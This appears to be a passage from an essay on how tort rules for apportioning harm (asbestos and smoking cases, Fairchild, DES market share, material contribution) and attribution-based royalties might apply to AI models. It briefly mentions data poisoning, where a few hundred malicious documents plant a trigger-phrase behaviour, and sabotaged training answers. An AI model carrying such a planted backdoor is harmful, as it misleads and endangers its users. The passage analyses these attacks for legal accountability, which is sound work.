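A court that awards compensation has to name a sum, even if it cannot measure blame. Greenland and Robins propose a scheme for a patient with two exposures, x and y, for which different parties are responsible. Let A_x be the proportion of such patients whose disease is attributable only to x, A_y the proportion attributable only to y, and A_xy the proportion attributable to both. If V is the value of the loss and P is the part of the jointly caused cases that we charge to the party responsible for x, the payments are

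x pays (A_x + P × A_xy) × V

y pays (A_y + (1 − P) × A_xy) × V.

We can apply this to the Norwegian figures for smoking and asbestos, assuming that for no patient would each exposure have been enough on its own (p = 0). Smoking alone then accounts for 18.4% of the cases among people with both exposures, asbestos alone for 12.2%, and the two together for 66.7%. The table shows what a tobacco company and an asbestos company would each pay towards a loss of $100,000.

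| Part of the joint cases charged to the asbestos company | Asbestos company pays | Tobacco company pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,200 | $85,100 |
| Half | $45,600 | $51,800 |
| All | $78,900 | $18,400 |

The patient receives about $97,300 in every row. Without such a scheme, each company might pay its full excess fraction, and the patient would receive about $164,000 for a $100,000 loss.

Epidemiologists can estimate the three proportions of excess cases from good data, but no data can determine P. Greenland and Robins call choosing P "a legal rather than a scientific problem". We can regard the two exposures as equally responsible for the jointly caused cases, since both were necessary, but that doesn't mean the two parties should pay equally. In 1988, when they wrote, smokers with lung cancer who had worked with asbestos usually received full compensation from the party responsible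 for the asbestos.

The choice would matter even more in the earlier trigger-phrase example. At least 85.5% of the harmful outputs needed both the phrase and the training examples, so P would determine who pays for that share of the harm.

### Full liability for a small share

British courts have faced a disease whose cause they could not divide between its possible sources. Enid Costello died in 2006 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. She was an office worker at a steel drum factory from 1966 to 1984. Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz v Greif* explains that manufacturing released asbestos dust and that her duties took her all over the premises. Like other people, she had also breathed in small amounts of asbestos from the general atmosphere.

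The factory's owner, Greif, argued that it had increased her total exposure by only 18%, according to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*. That implies a risk ratio of about 1.18 and an excess fraction of about 15%, far below what the doubling rule requires. The UK Supreme Court still held Greif fully liable, as Luo and colleagues point out.

The court applied an exception named after an earlier case, Fairchild. The UK Supreme Court's press summary, *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), says the exception covers defendants whose breaches of duty "materially increase the risk" of mesothelioma. These defendants are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can recover the whole sum from any one of them. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) explains that the exception exists because medical science cannot determine which asbestos fibres caused the disease, which left victims unable to meet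 the usual standard of proof.

*Game of chance*, in the Solicitors Journal, recounts how the law on dividing these payments changed twice within a few years. In 2002, the judges in Fairchild made each negligent employer liable for the full damages. In 2006, the judges in Barker v Corus made each liable only for its relative contribution to the risk, but Parliament soon reversed that decision. An employer responsible for a quarter of the risk would have owed the full damages, then a quarter of them, then the full damages again. The changes came from different views about who should bear the loss, particularly when some employers no longer exist, not from new evidence about asbestos.

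### Dividing liability by market share

American courts have sometimes divided liability without knowing whose product caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), two women sued makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage. They alleged that the drug had given them cancer years later, but couldn't identify which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed each maker's share of the market to determine its share of the damages.

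Suppose 1,000 women each suffered a loss of $100,000 and one company supplied 30% of the pills. It would pay each woman $30,000, or $30 million in total. If its pills were as dangerous as the other companies', it would have caused about 300 of the cancers, so $30 million is also roughly the value of the harm it did. But it would be paying about 700 women it had not injured. Dissenting in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Justice Richardson objected that the women could receive damages "without any proof that any defendant caused or even probably caused" their injuries.

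A market share in Sindell is therefore closer to the probability that a company supplied the drug than to a measure of its contribution to the harm. The asbestos and smoking shares instead divide an illness between two exposures that may both have helped to cause it.

### Should these rules apply to AI?

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that market-share liability suits AI well because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models resemble one another, and some harms may take years to appear, as the DES cancers did. The rule would also encourage companies to keep track of the products they release. However, Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply it beyond DES, partly because it requires interchangeable products.

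The rule would help only some people harmed by AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for career advice usually knows which company runs it, but the victims of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used. The rule is also a poor fit for suppliers of training data, because equal amounts of text can have very different effects, as they did in the career dataset.

A different English rule fits the problem of redundant training data better. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the principle of "material contribution to damage", which applies when several parties have each breached a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, endorsed its use in a July 2026 statement on AI harms. The statement is not binding but may influence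 judges.

Suppose four suppliers each carelessly let 100 malicious documents into a corpus. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour and 100 were not. Removing one supplier's documents would leave 300, which is still enough, so each supplier could escape liability under a but-for test by pointing to the others. Under the rule of material contribution, a court could hold each supplier liable. The blogger who described her abuse would not be liable, because she breached no duty of care.

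The case for extending the Fairchild exception is weaker. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce mentions the exception as a possible response when proving causation is systematically impossible, but courts have not applied it outside personal injury. The taskforce also suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. Unlike epidemiologists, who cannot repeat Costello's life without the factory, a developer can repeat a fine-tuning run without a contractor's answers. The exception would be easier to justify for pretraining, which costs too much to repeat, or if the developer has lost its records, although the taskforce says that courts can already draw inferences against whoever failed to keep records.

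American scholars disagree mainly about proof that a developer's carelessness made a difference. Suppose a developer skips a safety test and its model then gives advice that injures somebody. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer was careless and that the injury would not have happened if the developer had run the test. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's view that this will often be too difficult because the models are opaque. Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was not careless.

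Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For example, if a company fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Courts are also more lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a crew member who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was gone. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages.

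These courts first establish that the defendant was at fault, rather than inferring blame from causal share, and then accept weaker evidence that the fault caused the harm. A very precise attribution score might therefore matter less in court than an email in which a manager cancels a safety test. Ramakrishnan's examples show that judges can take this approach, but judges may not take it in AI cases.

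Both negligence and strict liability can discourage companies from gathering evidence. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download. If the developer offers the model only through its own servers, it can log who uses it, and victims of an attack can use the logs to prove causation. Releasing the weights is riskier but leaves less evidence. He argues that negligence at least partly corrects this incentive, because a court can treat the riskier release as careless. Training data attribution raises a similar concern, since a company that scores its training data before releasing a model may create evidence for future claimants.

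### Who gets sued

The lawsuits that Ramakrishnan discusses mainly target developers. Parents and other relatives have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies, which runs a service for talking to chatbot characters, over suicides and other deaths. In Raine v. OpenAI, the complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch GPT-4o before a rival's product. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the user already had a mental illness. One complaint accuses Microsoft of approving the launch knowing that testing had been cut short. These allegations concern decisions about testing and release, and none requires finding the training examples behind a reply.

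Scholars disagree about which legal rules should govern such cases. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, but would let a claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime. A federal court in Florida decided in 2025, in a case against Character Technologies, that a chatbot is a product, which makes claims about defective design possible. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that no single rule will suit every use of AI. They also think that courts can often judge whether a company behaved reasonably without knowing how its model reached a decision.

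The UK taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies. A&O Shearman reports that where no contract applies, the company that builds or deploys an application is more likely to be liable for negligence than the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, because the developer cannot foresee every use. A hospital may be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable care, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. Users who are careless can lose part of their damages. Mishcon de Reya gives the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

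Lior would hold liable whoever had the most control over the system. Early in its development this is usually the designer or trainer, but later it may be the owner or operator. If several parties share control, she would make them jointly and severally liable.

The taskforce includes data providers in the AI supply chain but discusses them much less than developers, deployers and professionals who use AI. This is reasonable for ordinary writers, who have no say in how a company trains or tests its model. A contractor who sells sabotaged answers is different, because the company can sue for breach of contract and the sabotage may also be a wrong against the users.

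### Paying the owners of training data

Paying data owners, unlike assigning blame, doesn't require showing that anyone was at fault. But someone paying songwriters, for example, still has to measure how much each song contributed and decide how to divide the credit for what several songs did together.

*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what royalties based on attribution scores would reward. It cites earlier studies in which a few training examples ranked as the most influential for almost every output. Suppose song A scores 8 for every generated piece, song B scores 2 for jazz and 0 for folk, and song C scores 0 for jazz and 2 for folk. If a $1 royalty for each piece is split in proportion to these scores, song A gets 80 cents whether the user asked for jazz or folk.

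Han and colleagues therefore split every score into three parts. The global part is a training example's average score over all outputs, the group part is what a cluster of outputs shares beyond that average, and the specific part is the remainder for one output. In the example, removing the global part lowers song A's score to 0 and leaves song B with +1 for jazz and −1 for folk. If only positive scores earn money, song B now gets the whole dollar for a jazz piece.

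Researchers fine-tuned four music generators on 30,000 ten-second extracts from 10,000 tracks, generated 480 pieces with each, and scored the extracts with six attribution methods and three variants. The global part accounted for 1.4% to 65% of the variation in the scores, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. Most of this range came from the choice of method. For one generator, the figure was 2.2% with a version of TRAK and 65% with TracIn, on the same training data and music.

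The global part of the scores reflects at least some real influence on the model. When Han and colleagues removed the tenth of the extracts with the highest global scores and repeated the fine-tuning, the model gave its earlier outputs a lower probability than after a random removal. The difference was small, less than 0.02 in log-probability per token, but it appeared for all four generators with both methods they tested.

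Han and colleagues suggest that the global part is closer to a general payment for training than to a royalty for a particular piece. STIM's plan already makes a similar distinction. The specific part is a possible basis for royalties on particular pieces, but it depends on how the outputs are grouped. When Han and colleagues grouped them by similar scores instead of by genre, about half of the 50 highest-ranked extracts for each piece changed with three of the methods, and 20% to 36% changed with the others.

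Even a stable ranking would not determine how much to pay. Han and colleagues rescale the scores to average zero for each output, which leaves no positive total to divide. The 65% is a share of the variation in the scores and cannot be read as a share of the royalties.

Other industries have settled such questions by convention. Luo and colleagues describe online advertisers who give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked, although earlier advertisements can make people respond more strongly to later ones. An AI company that paid only for documents its model retrieved while answering would be using a similar rule. The rule would be easy to administer, but the company would pay nothing for what the model learned in training.

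Some data owners may not need a detailed division. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single method can serve everybody because creators, users and companies want different things from attribution. A blanket licence may be enough for creators who mainly want an income, but a writer who wants to build a reputation as an expert needs readers to see her name beside the claims that came from her work.

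### Matching the quantity to the purpose

Repair, prevention and blame also require different information when a model's outputs are harmful. A company that wants to repair the career model can fine-tune it on good advice without knowing which bad answers did the most damage. To prevent the problem from recurring, it needs to know how a change in its data or testing would affect future models. For blame, attribution scores matter most if somebody had them in time to act. A manager who saw before release that one dataset was making the model dangerous, and released the model anyway, is more to blame than one who didn't know.

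| Purpose | Quantity needed | Role of attribution scores |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a model | Change in this model's rate of harmful answers after a particular edit or further training | Suggesting which changes to test |
| Preventing recurrence | Average change over new training runs and expected prompts if the company alters its data or procedures | Suggesting which sources to remove or rewrite, separately and together |
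| Auditing | Effects of removing each source and of training on it alone, with and without the prompt, and the range for the probability of necessity of a particular output | Narrowing the list of sources to test |
| Compensating victims | Value of the loss, the excess or etiologic fraction, and a legal rule for jointly caused harm | Supporting evidence, if retraining confirms it |
| Compensating data owners | A sum to divide, a measure of contribution, and an agreed rule for dividing it | One possible measure of contribution |
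| Blaming | What each party knew or should have known, what it intended, and what it could have done differently | Evidence of knowledge, if the party had the scores before acting |
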